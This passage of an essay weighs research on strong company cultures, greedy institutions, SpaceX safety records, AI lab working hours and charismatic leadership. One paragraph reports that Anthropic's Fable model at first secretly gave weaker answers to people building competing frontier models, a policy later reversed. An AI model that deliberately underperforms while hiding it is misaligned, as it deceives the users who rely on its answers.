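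Their ratings of cultural strength came from outsiders in the same industry, who presumably knew which firms were doing well. A successful firm with an ordinary culture might have scored highly just because people talk about how successful firms do things. This bias would make strong cultures look more useful than they are, which makes it more significant that many poor performers had them too.

The sociologist Ronald Burt reanalyzed Kotter and Heskett's data and concluded that the value of a strong culture depends on the market, according to a Chicago Booth article about his work. Strong cultures were an advantage in highly competitive industries such as clothing, where firms sell similar things and gain a lot from cheaper coordination. Coordination is cheaper in a strong culture because employees who know what they are supposed to do need less supervision, and colleagues correct one another.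 Strong cultures brought no advantage in the beverage business, where competition was weaker. Burt thought culture was also irrelevant to performance in complex, fast-changing markets.

In 2002, Jesper Sørensen used the same data to study how steady firms' results were. One of his measures was operating cash flow, roughly the money left from sales after paying to make and sell the goods. Firms with strong cultures had steadier results in stable industries, but this benefit disappeared in volatile ones. Chatman and colleagues summarize the finding more harshly, saying that strong-culture firms had less reliable and ultimately weaker results in turbulent conditions. Sørensen argued that people who agree on goals and methods carry out a plan consistently, which helps only while the plan is right.

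Other early studies were often poor. *Firm Culture and Leadership as Firm Performance Predictors* (Wilderom and van den Berg, 2000) describes a review of the ten main ones, none of which showed that culture solidly predicts performance. Only three measured performance after measuring culture, and six covered 5 to 34 organizations. One of the ten, Denison and Mishra's *Toward a Theory of Organizational Culture and Effectiveness* (1995), linked a sense of mission to profitability, and adaptability to growth, but measured mission and adaptability with two questions each.

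### How a company can teach newcomers too fast

James March, an organization theorist at Stanford, described a mechanism in 1991 that could explain Sørensen's result. A company can exploit what it already knows, by doing familiar work more cheaply and reliably, or explore by trying new things, most of which will fail. Exploitation brings returns that are sooner and more certain, so companies tend to drift towards it and gradually stop learning.

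In March's model, reality is a set of yes-or-no facts. The organization has official beliefs about those facts, called its "code", and each member has their own beliefs. Members gradually adopt the code, while the organization revises it to match the members whose beliefs are more accurate than the code. The result depends heavily on how fast each process runs.

Suppose a company's handbook has answers to ten questions about its market, and six are right. The company hires five engineers who would each get seven right. They make different mistakes, and on each of the four questions where the handbook is wrong, most of them know the right answer. If the company converts them to the handbook's answers within a month, each engineer will drop from seven right answers to six, and nobody will be left to notice the four mistakes. If the company takes a year, managers have time to see that the newcomers'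 ideas are working and to copy the answers that most of them share. If the managers correct three mistakes this way, the handbook will have nine right answers, and so will the engineers once they have learned it.

Similarly, in March's simulations, organizations that socialized people slowly ended up knowing more. But learning stopped once everyone agreed, so if the world then changed, the organization fell behind unless new people kept arriving. Hiring for fit makes this problem worse, because recruits who already agree with the handbook can't correct it.

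The model leaves out the problems caused when five engineers work from different assumptions for a year. A startup with enough money for six months may be right to get them to accept its handbook quickly and hope the handbook is good enough.

### Agreement combined with experiment

Chatman and colleagues thought this line of argument overlooked companies like Intel, where the norm is to disagree. They predicted that consensus would help even in a fast-changing industry if people also felt strongly that they should adapt. To test this, in 2009 they asked business-school graduates working at large American technology firms to sort 54 statements, such as "fast moving" and "being precise", by how typical they were of their employer. They measured each firm's consensus by how closely these rankings matched, rather than by its reputation outside. They then compared the 2012 results of the 39 firms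 with enough data, allowing for size, type of business and earlier results.

Consensus helped most where adaptability was a strong norm. The interaction between the two, which measures how much adaptability changes the effect of consensus, was 0.30 for net income, 0.20 for revenue and 0.34 for operating cash flow in standardized units, although the cash-flow result was only marginally significant. Very roughly, the revenue figure means that an extra standard deviation of consensus went with about a fifth of a standard deviation more revenue at a firm one standard deviation above average in adaptability, and nearly a fifth less at a firm equally far below average.

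The researchers were surprised to find that net income and revenue were lowest at firms that prized adaptability but agreed on little else. Firms with both high consensus and high adaptability had the most conflict. The researchers suspect that people at these firms treated arguments as a normal part of the work, while arguments at other firms interfered with it.

This is better evidence than Kotter and Heskett's, but 39 firms is a small sample, and employees, like outsiders, know whether their company is doing well, which may have influenced how they described its culture. The researchers used financial results from 2006 to 2008 to check whether earlier success could explain the pattern, and only one of nine tests suggested that it could.

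Later studies give the idea some support. Kotrba and co-authors (2012) found that firms that were both consistent and adaptable did well on sales growth and market value relative to book value, but the interaction between the two traits was negative for return on assets. The combination may therefore help growth and investors' expectations more than current profits.

*Duality in Diversity*, a 2020 paper by Matthew Corritore, Amir Goldberg and Sameer Srivastava, used software to analyze employees' online reviews of nearly 500 public companies. Profitability tended to worsen where employees described the culture differently from one another. Companies had more success with patents and higher market valuations where each employee described the culture in many different ways. This suggests that a company can benefit from varied ideas without splitting into factions, as long as each person holds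 several of them. However, people who write online reviews are an unusual sample of employees, and the halo effect applies to their reviews too.

### Startups built on commitment

In the mid-1990s, James Baron and Michael Hannan began following nearly 200 young technology companies in Silicon Valley. They asked how each founder had originally planned to hire people, keep them and control their work. Some founders had a "star" model, which meant recruiting the most talented people available and giving them interesting work and freedom. Others had a "commitment" model, which meant trying to make employees feel part of something like a family, hiring people who fitted the company's values, and relying on colleagues to keep one another in line. The commitment model is close to what Collins and Porras recommend.

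The commitment startups were the least likely to fail and the most likely to go public. Once public, however, they grew in market value more slowly than the star companies. Baron and Hannan also found that companies that changed their employment model lost people and became more likely to fail.

March's model suggests that shared commitment may help a small company survive while it has few other advantages, then become a handicap when the market changes and everyone thinks alike. But founders who can inspire commitment may also be better founders in other ways. The commitment companies were a minority of the sample, so a few lucky ones could have had a large effect on the results.

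A founder can't get these benefits just by announcing values. Chicago Booth's *Strong Corporate Culture Leads to Strong Performance* reports that Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales found that the values companies proclaim appeared irrelevant to their performance. But companies did better when employees thought top managers were trustworthy and ethical. Thompson, Sull and Kang (2020) note that this held for return on sales and for Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets.

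Employees may find their bosses more trustworthy when the company is making money. Guiso and his co-authors also found that publicly traded companies are less able to sustain integrity as a value. Baron and Hannan's commitment startups began to lag after they went public.

### The decline of Digital Equipment

Digital Equipment, which most readers recognize as Kunda's "Tech", is hard for all of these theories to explain. Its culture was strong, but it encouraged employees to argue and to do what they thought was right. *In Search of Excellence* counted it among America's best-run companies in 1982, and by the end of the decade it was the world's second-largest computer maker. In 1992 the board forced out its founder, Ken Olsen, and in 1998 a rival, Compaq, bought the company.

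Edgar Schein, an MIT psychologist who advised Olsen for decades, told the story in *DEC Is Dead, Long Live DEC* (2003). Engineers at Digital argued over technical questions because they believed an idea that survived the argument was probably good. Whoever had proposed the idea then had to carry it out. This worked well when the people arguing knew and respected one another. By the time Digital had more than 100,000 employees, engineers were arguing with strangers and defending their own groups' products. Olsen disliked stopping projects that clever engineers believed in, and in 1982 the company launched three competing personal computers at about the same time, none of which did well.

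Schein also thought Digital lacked a "money gene". Its engineers wanted to build elegant machines and found it hard to care about cheap, standard ones. The managers who did care never had enough influence.

Digital's employees argued constantly about machines, but much less about the assumption that good engineering would sell itself. If Chatman and colleagues had surveyed the company, it might well have scored highly for experimenting and for having few rules. Someone defending their theory could reply that Digital had lost its consensus by then and had become one of the "warring factions". That may be true, but if Digital had survived, the same person could have called those quarrels healthy debate.

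Culture may not have been the main cause of Digital's decline. Other minicomputer makers, such as Wang, Prime and Data General, also collapsed or shrank as cheap microprocessors took away their market. IBM had a strong culture too and was in serious trouble at about the same time. It recovered under Lou Gerstner, who joined from a food and tobacco company in 1993. Collins, however, advised companies to promote their leaders from within, and reported only four chief executives hired from outside in more than 1,700 combined years of visionary-company history. IBM needed a leader who hadn't grown up with its assumptions, and Digital might have needed one too.

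### Which findings fit AI labs

Few industries are as volatile as AI, where a lab's technology can change from month to month. Yet some of the labs' central beliefs predate the labs. Before starting Anthropic, its founders thought that AI would become extremely powerful and could be catastrophic, and that it was better for careful people to build it. OpenAI's founders held a version of this view in 2015. Sørensen's finding suggests that a strong culture won't make the labs any steadier. Chatman and colleagues' finding suggests that it could still help them a great deal if employees feel strongly that they should experiment.

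Whether a cult-like culture helps a company adapt depends on what its employees agree about. A researcher who is sure that AI matters more than anything else can still drop a training method as soon as it stops working, because training runs quickly produce results that are hard to dispute. A lab can therefore be as flexible as 3M about technical methods.

Beliefs about where AI is heading, and who ought to build it, are harder to test. They also differ from most of the ideologies in *Built to Last*, such as Nordstrom's devotion to customer service, which is a value that events can't prove false. The belief that a safety-minded company makes AI safer by competing at the frontier is partly a claim about the world, so it could be wrong. Employees might never revise that belief, even if they revise their methods every week.

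So far, AI has advanced about as quickly as these founders expected, so in March's terms the handbook has been right about a very important question. A company loses little by teaching people a correct handbook quickly. But Digital's handbook was also right for about 25 years before it stopped being right.

Chatman and colleagues' result is also hard to apply to a lab that promises caution. Firms scored higher on their adaptability scale for risk-taking, speed and not having many rules, and lower for "being careful", which was the item most strongly tied to the scale. A reckless lab could score very well and might make more money for three years. All of these studies mainly measured business results and didn't count accidents, so a culture that is good for revenue could still be bad for safety.

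The research is also hard to apply to Google DeepMind, Meta's AI researchers and xAI, because each is part of a company with a large business outside AI. A fair test would have to separate the lab's culture from its parent company's.

### Whether mission explains Anthropic's speed

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety* (2026), argued that shared belief makes Anthropic faster than its rivals. The company had about 2,000 employees and said it had launched more than 30 products and features in January. OpenAI had twice as many people, and Microsoft had 228,000, but both had struggled to ship anything with as much impact. Olson thought Anthropic's staff avoided the internal friction that slows corporate bureaucracies because they agreed on what they were there to do. Olson added that the focus on safety had made the models more honest, which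 attracted business customers.

Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) makes a similar case by comparing Anthropic with OpenAI. After ChatGPT's success, OpenAI had to become a consumer technology company while many of its people still thought of it as a research laboratory. Stratechery describes OpenAI as "at war with itself" and says it lost many talented employees to Anthropic, where the talent, mission and business were aligned. This fits Baron and Hannan's finding that startups suffer when they change organizational models.

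Still, there are other explanations for Anthropic's speed. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about Google DeepMind, told Olson that a sense of fighting for a noble cause may well help. But he also credited Anthropic's focus on a coding tool and business customers while OpenAI pursued several markets at once. Small companies often move faster than huge ones, whatever their employees believe. Anthropic could also use its own models to speed up its work, since models are increasingly useful for building their successors, as Stratechery notes. The mission might matter mainly because it attracts good researchers, who would work fast even if they disagreed about a lot.

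Timing is a bigger problem for Olson's argument. Anthropic has had its mission since 2021, but OpenAI was plainly ahead for several years. Anthropic says it had a working chatbot in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and held it back partly because it feared starting a race. So the mission that supposedly makes the company fast helped slow it down then. Something else must have changed, and the coding tool is a good candidate.

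The halo effect is a worry here too. Olson wrote just after a new Anthropic legal product had apparently set off a $300 billion fall in software and financial shares. If the product had failed, a columnist could have blamed the same devotion for making employees ignore their customers.

Even if unity makes Anthropic faster, some of the friction it removes may be useful. When Anthropic released its Fable model in 2026, it included safeguards that would make the model worse at helping people build competing frontier models, without telling them. The company soon reversed the policy and said Fable would openly route such requests to an older model. Stratechery took the original policy as a sign that Anthropic thinks nobody else should be building frontier models. At a company with more internal friction, someone might have held up the launch by asking how customers would feel about a model that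 secretly gave them worse answers.

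## Companies that claim the whole person: greedy institutions, SpaceX and Tesla

Shared belief may help a company move fast, but so does having employees who work most evenings and weekends. Sociologists describe two kinds of organization that take up nearly all of a person's life. A total institution keeps people in one place under one authority. A greedy institution demands its members' full loyalty, but they are free to leave.

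### Total and greedy institutions

Most adults sleep, work and enjoy themselves in different places and with different people, and no single authority plans their whole day. The sociologist Erving Goffman studied places without these separations, such as asylums and prisons. *Extracts from Erving Goffman* defines a total institution as a place where many people in the same position live and work, cut off from wider society for a long time, in an "enclosed, formally administered round of life". They do almost everything in a group, on a schedule set by others and supervised by a small staff. Because one authority runs everything, a patient who is rude to a nurse at breakfast may lose a privilege in the evening.

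A company campus with free dinners, a gym and a laundry looks a little like this, but its employees have their own homes and can resign by email. There is also usually no division like the one between inmates and staff, since managers often work the same hours as everyone else.

The idea of a greedy institution fits the campus much better. Coser (1974), in *Greedy institutions*, used the term for organizations that seek exclusive and undivided loyalty without locking anybody in. They make membership attractive and weaken the rival claims of family, friends and other work. Lewis Coser's examples included the Jesuits, live-in servants and utopian communities. Some of these communities forbade sex, while others forbade couples to be exclusive. Both rules were meant to stop couples from diverting their devotion from the group to each other.

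Long hours alone don't make a company greedy in this sense. A hospital may need a surgeon to work 70 hours a week during an epidemic without trying to control what the surgeon does outside those hours. A company that treats a day off for a sister's wedding as a sign of weak commitment is greedier, even if it asks for fewer hours.

Free entry doesn't always distinguish the two either, because monks and many soldiers choose to enter places where they will live under one authority. Sundberg, in *The Promise of Total Institutions in the Sociology of Organizations*, compares regiments and monasteries as "voluntary total institutions". The sociologist Susie Scott describes a middle case, the "reinventive institution", which people join to become somebody better. In *Total institutions and reinvented identities*, she writes that they willingly discard their former identities. Her article *Revisiting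 the total institution* adds that such places appear to celebrate members' autonomy while controlling them through mutual surveillance, much as the teams at ISE Communications did. A residential coding boot camp might qualify. Most companies don't, since people join them for a job, but a lab comes closer for a recruit who hopes it will turn them into someone who matters to history.

### How bankers came to overwork by choice

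*Dualism at Work* (Michel, 2015) offers the most detailed explanation of why people who can leave a greedy institution instead work until they are ill. Alexandra Michel, who had worked at a Wall Street bank, followed four groups of new recruits at two investment banks for 13 years. She observed them for about 7,000 hours in the first two years, often for 80 to 120 hours a week to match their schedules, and did more than 700 formal interviews.

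The banks told these recruits that they were free, and nobody set their hours. But the recruits filled in time sheets and began trying to beat their own records for time worked, even though the banks did not track the hours. They sat on an open floor where anyone might be listening, so they monitored their own behavior. Secretaries worked in shifts around the clock, and the banks provided dinner, a gym and a car home, which removed most of the reasons to stop working. One recruit told Michel that they could never work for a company that required them to be there from nine to five. When Michel pointed out that they worked far more than 40 hours a week, the recruit answered that this was their own choice.

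The bankers coped physically for the first three years. Breakdowns started in the fourth, and by the sixth every banker was fighting their own body. Most responded by pushing themselves harder. One, who had gained 60 pounds and developed diabetes, took up running for two hours a day, often at midnight, and permanently damaged his back and joints. From about the sixth year, some 40% were so ill that they stopped fighting and began to rest when exhausted, while most of the others carried on until they left.

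The bankers usually noticed what had been driving them only when illness forced them to work differently. Until then, as one vice president said, "you think it is you who is making the decisions". This is a milder version of Lalich's bounded choice. When bankers moved to other organizations, even ones they had chosen for an easier life, they kept the same routines and made their new colleagues work harder too.

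Michel picked these banks because they were extreme, and the banks did not let her reveal how many people she followed or how many left. Without a comparison group, the study can't show how much of the illness came from the work, although it is hard to attribute a whole group of people in their early thirties breaking down within two years to chance. The study may also understate the role of money. Part of the bankers' pay was a performance bonus, and some might have worked almost as hard without the open floor or the free dinners.

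The banks had no real mission, so a company can take over people's lives while asking them to believe only that they are very good at their jobs.

### What a calling costs

Zookeepers are nearly the opposite of bankers. They have low pay and few chances of promotion, but their work has a great deal of meaning. Bunderson and Thompson (2009), in *The call of the wild*, interviewed American keepers and then surveyed more than 900 at 157 zoos in the United States and Canada. Keepers who felt the work was their calling found it more meaningful and identified more strongly with their occupation. They were also more likely to see the work as a moral duty and to give up pay, comfort and free time for it.

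The zookeepers with the strongest callings also earned less. In BYU News' *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices*, Jeffery Thompson suggests that managers may pay them less "because they know you won't quit". That's possible, but a survey can't establish it. Keepers with a weaker calling may have held out for better-paid jobs, or badly paid keepers may have convinced themselves that they do the work for love.

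The keepers, who saw their work as a calling, also held their zoos to a higher standard and felt moral outrage when they disagreed with management. They were more devoted to the animals than to their employer, so they could judge the employer by how it treated the animals. Engineers who join a lab because of AI safety may be just as ready to object, but also easier to overwork.

Most people with callings seem to do well. Dobrow, Weisman and colleagues (2023), in *Calling and the Good Life*, combined 201 studies and found that callings had a stronger link with a good life than recent critics had argued. The link was stronger for work than for life as a whole, and stronger for a sense of purpose than for pleasure. They suggest that a moderate calling may help people while an extreme one harms them. If so, the average result would be a poor guide to how the most devoted employees fare.

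Another danger of passion is that other people think it more legitimate to treat passionate workers badly, as Kim, Campbell and colleagues found in *Understanding contemporary forms of exploitation* (2020). The research had more than 2,400 participants in total, according to Duke University's summary, *Love your job?* (2019). In one experiment, participants read about an artist who was either strongly passionate about his job or less so. Those who read about the strongly passionate artist thought it more acceptable for his boss to make him leave a day at the park with his family, or clean the office bathroom. Two beliefs explained the effect: that he would have volunteered anyway, and that the work was its own reward.

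Participants also made the reverse inference, from mistreatment to passion. When they read about a doctoral student whose adviser was verbally abusive and set unreasonable deadlines, they assumed the student was more passionate than one whose adviser behaved decently. So a manager who sees a full office on a Sunday may conclude that everyone loves being there. Kim and colleagues measured opinions about invented workers, not how managers treat real ones. Even so, the experiments suggest that a decent manager at a mission-driven company could ask too much of people without noticing.

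### SpaceX, Tesla and the "hardcore" demand

Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 and wants it to put people on Mars so that humanity can survive a disaster on Earth. Tesla, which he also runs, set out to speed up the move from fossil fuels to sustainable energy. Both missions imply that a delay harms everybody, which makes it awkward to ask for a weekend off. In 2018 Musk wrote that nobody ever changed the world on 40 hours a week. Fortune (2024) describes long hours, weekend work and rigid deadlines as hallmarks of his companies.

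He made the demand most openly at Twitter, which he bought in 2022 and later renamed X. In an email that November, he told staff that they would need to be "extremely hardcore" and work long hours at high intensity. They had until the next day to agree, and anyone who didn't would leave with three months' pay. Most greedy institutions don't state their terms so plainly or pay people who refuse them. But the deadline gave staff little time to decide, which was especially hard for anyone whose visa depended on the job.

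Worksafe, a California safety group, calculated that injuries at Tesla's Fremont factory were 31% more common in 2015 than in the car industry as a whole. Tesla replied in 2017 that it had since brought its rate below the industry average.

The evidence on SpaceX is more detailed. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of Reuters* reproduces a November 2023 investigation that documented at least 600 injuries to SpaceX workers since 2014, including eight accidents that led to amputations, and one death. Lonnie LeBlanc, a former Marine, died in 2014. There were no straps to hold down a load of foam insulation on a truck, so he sat on it, and the wind blew him off. In January 2022 a part flew off an engine during a pressure test and fractured Francisco Cabada's skull. He was still in a coma nearly two years later. Former employees said senior managers had heard warnings about the tests for at least a year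 and had rejected a new training program because it would cause delays. Two of them said engineers had already found a flaw in the part.

Reuters compared 2022 injury rates at four SpaceX sites with the space-industry average of 0.8 per 100 workers:

| Site | Injuries or illnesses per 100 workers |
|---|---|
| Brownsville, Texas (manufacturing and launch) | 4.8 |
| McGregor, Texas (rocket testing) | 2.7 |
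| Hawthorne, California (manufacturing) | 1.8 |
| Redmond, Washington | 0.8 |

The Brownsville rate was also roughly double the rate for American construction. That is a better comparison than the average, because people at Brownsville were welding rockets in tents and building a launch pad, which is closer to heavy construction than to most space work.

SpaceX did not answer the agency's questions. After Cabada's accident, it argued to California's safety regulator that it trained people extensively, that it had tested the part and that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the failure. It said responsibility lay with its "responsible engineers", each of whom answers for a component. The federal regulator considers the employer responsible, whatever titles it gives people.

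More than a dozen current and former employees told Reuters that SpaceX's poor safety came partly from Musk's dislike of bureaucracy and partly from a belief that the company was urgently creating a refuge from a dying Earth. Tom Moline, an engineer SpaceX had fired, said the company used the mission to justify "casting aside anything that could stand in the way". Moline had a grievance, but many of the other employees were not involved in his dispute.

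The mission can't be the whole explanation, because Redmond had the same mission and an ordinary injury rate. Brownsville had more dangerous work, tighter deadlines, managers in their twenties and new recruits using welding tools without training. Some workers slept at the site so they could work more than 80 hours a week. The injured workers were often technicians and welders, and there's little sign that they had taken the job because of Mars. As at Kunda's Tech, the ideology was probably strongest among engineers and managers. But at SpaceX, devoted managers could put workers who had never shared their commitment at risk of injury.

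### The engineering record

SpaceX was the first private company to send people into orbit, and its reusable rockets have greatly cut launch costs. By June 2025 it had carried 65 people into space on 18 flights and brought them all back, according to the National Mediation Board's *53 NMB No. 8* (2026), a legal opinion about the company. Tesla made electric cars that many people wanted to buy at a time when most established carmakers treated electric cars as a sideline. These results count against the view that such cultures only burn people out.

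Some engineers also valued the work, and told Reuters that they relished their creative colleagues and the lack of red tape. One, Chris Cunnington, thought SpaceX had struck a good balance between speed and safety. He had worked at McGregor, where the injury rate was more than three times the average, so he may have been in a safer part of the site or thought the risk was worth it. Employees also owned shares that had risen enormously, which may have made the hours look better in hindsight.

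The contrast between the astronauts and the welders suggests that a company with an intense mission can be extremely careful about some things. Rocket explosions are public, and NASA, which had paid SpaceX $11.8 billion by 2023, had good reason to check how its astronauts would travel. Hardly anyone was checking on the welders. SpaceX sites failed to file annual injury figures for most of the years in which the law required them, and Reuters found no penalty for it. After a crane dropped a steel tube and crushed a worker's hand, the company got its fine reduced from $43,506 to $8,701. The mission gave managers a reason to hurry everywhere, but they seem to have taken the most shortcuts where no outsider would stop them.

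### The 2022 open letter

In June 2022 a group of SpaceX employees circulated an internal letter about Musk. Engadget's *The NLRB just gave up on SpaceX workers* recounts that the letter referred to reports of sexual misconduct by Musk, which he has denied, and called him "a frequent source of distraction and embarrassment". Its writers asked the company to separate itself from Musk's personal brand, which they thought was getting in the way of the work, but they didn't attack the mission. They resemble the zookeepers who held their zoo to a higher standard because they cared about the animals.

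SpaceX fired several of those involved. Its president, Gwynne Shotwell, told staff that the letter had interrupted people's work and that some colleagues had felt bullied into signing. The fired engineers said in their complaint that they had heard the letter described as an "extremist act", according to International Employment Lawyer. Dismissal is a severe penalty for sending mass emails during working hours, even if an employer can reasonably object to them. Everyone else at the company could see that they might lose their jobs for criticizing Musk.

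Eight of the engineers took the case to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects the right of most private-sector employees to act together over their working conditions. In January 2024 the agency accused SpaceX of firing them illegally. SpaceX sued the next day, arguing that the agency's structure was unconstitutional, and a federal appeals court put the agency's hearing on hold.

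SpaceX also argued that it was covered by the Railway Labor Act, a separate law for railroads and airlines. In January 2026 the National Mediation Board, which administers that law, agreed, reasoning that rockets pass through the same airspace as airplanes and that SpaceX offers its services to the public because its website invites customers to email the sales department. Labor Relations Update (2026) reports that the labor board dismissed the engineers' case for lack of jurisdiction on February 9. No one had ruled on whether the firings were legal, though more than three years had passed since the engineers complained.

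### xAI after its merger with SpaceX

Musk brought the same demands to xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026. That month he told xAI staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration" (Bloomberg, *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart*, 2026). Half of the founding team had already left. Musk later said that xAI "wasn't built right" and that he was rebuilding it from the ground up (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, 2026). By the end of March, all of his co-founders had left.

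The Next Web (2026) argued that Musk's methods work less well in AI research because the best researchers have plenty of alternatives and little patience with instability. An aerospace engineer who wants to build huge reusable rockets has few possible employers, while an AI researcher can choose among several labs. This fits Coser's idea that a greedy institution depends on being more attractive than its rivals. But xAI's co-founders may have had other reasons to leave. The company had just been valued at $250 billion, so they could presumably afford to, and Musk was reorganizing it around them. Curry (2026), in *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*, notes that two who left in February spoke warmly of their time there, although people who leave with valuable shares seldom criticize the company.

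A former xAI engineer made a more serious charge in a 2026 lawsuit, claiming that the company fired him after he raised safety concerns, as Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports. This is one side of a legal dispute, but it resembles the SpaceX firings closely enough to be worth watching.

Musk's reported remarks to staff in 2026 were more about rivals than about saving humanity. In August he told employees of Cursor, an AI coding company that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion, that xAI had "fallen behind", according to an account from five anonymous insiders relayed in *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026). By November he was warning engineers that they could be fired for wasting AI chips that two competitors were paying billions to rent, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen,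 2026).

### Working hours at the other labs

TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) summarizes the BBC's 2026 interviews with current and former workers at several AI companies. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic described weeks-long development pushes that required more than 90 hours of work a week. One former OpenAI employee said they had worked at least 70 hours most weeks, and described frequent crisis meetings and "super cut-throat" performance reviews. These are a few people's recollections, and those who talk to journalists about overwork have probably experienced more of it than most employees.

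Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in June 2025, gave a similar account of the busiest weeks in a largely admiring essay about the company the next month. He had returned early from paternity leave to help build Codex, a coding agent that a team of fewer than 20 people took from the first lines of code to launch in seven weeks. Most nights he worked until eleven or midnight, then woke with his newborn at half past five and was back at the office by seven. He clearly loved it, though he said it was the hardest he had worked in nearly ten years.

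Nothing in the essay suggests that anyone forced French-Owen to come back. Coser's theory would predict this, since members of a greedy institution choose it voluntarily, even over a new baby. But a person might also make that choice once for an exciting project. French-Owen left soon afterwards and said there was no personal drama behind it, so he was evidently free to go.

Meta workers told the BBC that managers moved people onto AI teams with little warning, a practice employees called being "drafted". A former employee said that anyone who refused would have to quit. Meta has reportedly softened the practice since. A greedy institution tries to make people feel they have volunteered, so Meta's draft is better described as an ordinary employer using its power.

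Lives outside the office also overlap. When the foundation Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, one of them Dario Amodei, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works. These friendships came first and no company arranged them, whereas Coser's institutions pull people away from the friends they already have. But the effect on a dissenter could be much the same, because someone whose partner and housemates all work at one lab, or believe in it, would risk those relationships as well as a job by turning against it. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the labs' thousands of newer employees live like this.

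### Mission, pay, competition and short time horizons

Staff at other AI companies work just as hard without a mission to save the world, as they did at Michel's banks. Rilla, a New York startup that makes software for sales teams, spends $1.7 million a year on housing stipends so that its staff can live near the office and work 72-hour weeks, according to *Rilla pays $1.7M a year in rent for 72-hour-week staff* (Stan, 2026).

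Pay alone could explain much of this commitment. Researchers at the leading labs can earn more than bankers, often in shares whose value depends on the company staying ahead. Even an employee who cared nothing for the lab's mission could accept working 80 hours a week for four years in exchange for never having to work again.

Competition probably explains why hours at OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be longest in the weeks before a release, since a constant sense of mission would be unlikely to produce such peaks. In February 2025 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, told the staff working on its Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" of productivity, and gave the race to build human-level AI as the reason. The former OpenAI employee who had worked 70 hours a week later joined another AI startup and now works 50 to 60, except during sprints. This is only one case, but it suggests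 that hours depend on the company as well as on the person's beliefs about AI.

Short time horizons are harder to separate from the mission. Many people at the labs think the next few years will decide how AI turns out. Someone who believes that can treat exhaustion as temporary, and may feel it is far worse to take a holiday now than later. The belief would keep them working even if they felt no loyalty to any lab. It could also make them put off an objection until after the launch, and then until after the next one.

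The mission probably makes the hours feel worthwhile and leaving feel like desertion. A banker who is tired of banking can leave with a clear conscience, but that is harder for a safety researcher who believes that the outcome for humanity depends partly on their work. The researcher's manager may also honestly believe that the researcher wouldn't want to leave. The mission would then be more of a danger to people who are already overworked than a cause of their overwork.

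It may also be too early to see the damage. Anthropic has grown so much since Vendrov worked there that most of its employees have been with the company for less than four years. The bankers Michel studied were still fine at that stage, and proud of how little sleep they needed. If the 90-hour weeks at the labs end when the sprint does, employees may avoid the harm the bankers later suffered.

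## Charismatic leaders and their effect on judgment

Employees at a company with an intense mission often hear about that mission mainly from one person, usually a founder. Charismatic leadership is influence that rests on values, symbols and emotion, and on followers' belief that the leader has exceptional gifts. The sociologist Max Weber borrowed the word "charisma" from religious writing, where it means the gift of grace, to help explain why people obey without being forced.

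People may obey a tax inspector because the law requires it, or a king because his family has always ruled. Weber thought they obey a prophet because they believe in him personally. *Charisma* (Antonakis, Bastardoz and colleagues, 2016) describes how Weber contrasted this charismatic authority with bureaucracy. Charismatic leaders tend to appear in times of distress, and they break with custom, method and economic good sense. Their authority is precarious because followers may decide that a prophet has lost his gift if he fails repeatedly.

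When a charismatic leader dies, followers who want to carry on need some way to choose a successor, raise money and settle arguments, so they create offices and rules. Weber called this the routinization of charisma. Apple attempted something like it in 2008, while Steve Jobs was ill. It hired the dean of Yale's business school to set up an internal university where managers studied how the company had made its big decisions.

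In 1977 the management scholar Robert House proposed a psychological theory of charisma that researchers could test. House argued that charismatic leaders tie the work to ideological goals, set very high expectations, express confidence that people can meet them, and behave as they want their followers to behave. Followers then come to trust and identify with the leader, through ordinary psychological processes that could occur in an ordinary office.

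### Socialized and personalized leaders

In 1992 House and Jane Howell distinguished socialized charismatic leaders, who use their power to serve the group, from personalized ones, who use it to serve themselves. The same year, Howell and Bruce Avolio described how each kind behaves.

| | Socialized leader | Personalized leader |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Uses it for others | Uses it for personal gain |
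| Vision | Shapes it around followers' needs and hopes | Promotes their own |
| Criticism | Considers it and learns from it | Censures it |
| Communication | Listens as well as talks | Mostly talks |
| Followers | Encourages them to think for themselves | Expects them to accept decisions without question |

The table combines leaders' motives with their conduct, and the two don't always match. How leaders treat criticism matters more for judgment than whether they are selfish. A vain chief executive who enjoys an argument may make good decisions, while one who sincerely wants to save the world may see objections as obstacles to that goal.

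Followers may also influence which kind of leader they get. *Strength in Numbers*, a theoretical paper, argues that whether employees are passive or proactive affects a manager's mood and sense of power, which brings out different sides of the manager's charisma. If that's right, a company that hires people who admire its founder could bring out worse sides of the founder's charisma.

### Defining charisma by its effects

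Much of the research on charisma is flawed because it defines charisma partly by its effects. If researchers count a boss as charismatic because staff feel proud to work for them, they can't then test whether charisma makes staff proud. In *A Critical Assessment of Charismatic—Transformational Leadership Research*, van Knippenberg and Sitkin (2013) found this problem in the field's most widely used survey, the Multifactor Leadership Questionnaire, which mixes what leaders do with how followers feel about them. They also found no clear explanation of why the survey's parts belonged together, and recommended that researchers abandon the concept of charismatic-transformational leadership.

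Antonakis and colleagues agreed about the flaw but wanted to keep the concept of charisma and define it by what leaders do, as "values-based, symbolic, and emotion-laden leader signaling". By this definition, someone can be charismatic without influencing anybody, so experiments can test whether charisma works.

Fischer, Dietz and Antonakis (2023), in *A fatal flaw*, showed that leadership questionnaires can be badly misleading. In four experiments, people's ratings of a leader's style depended on things other than the leader's behavior, such as whether they had heard that the leader had been successful. The ratings predicted objective results even when the behavior stayed the same. This is the halo effect that Rosenzweig found in *Built to Last*, and it makes employees' admiration for the head of a booming AI company poor evidence of what that person does.

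### What a charismatic speech can do

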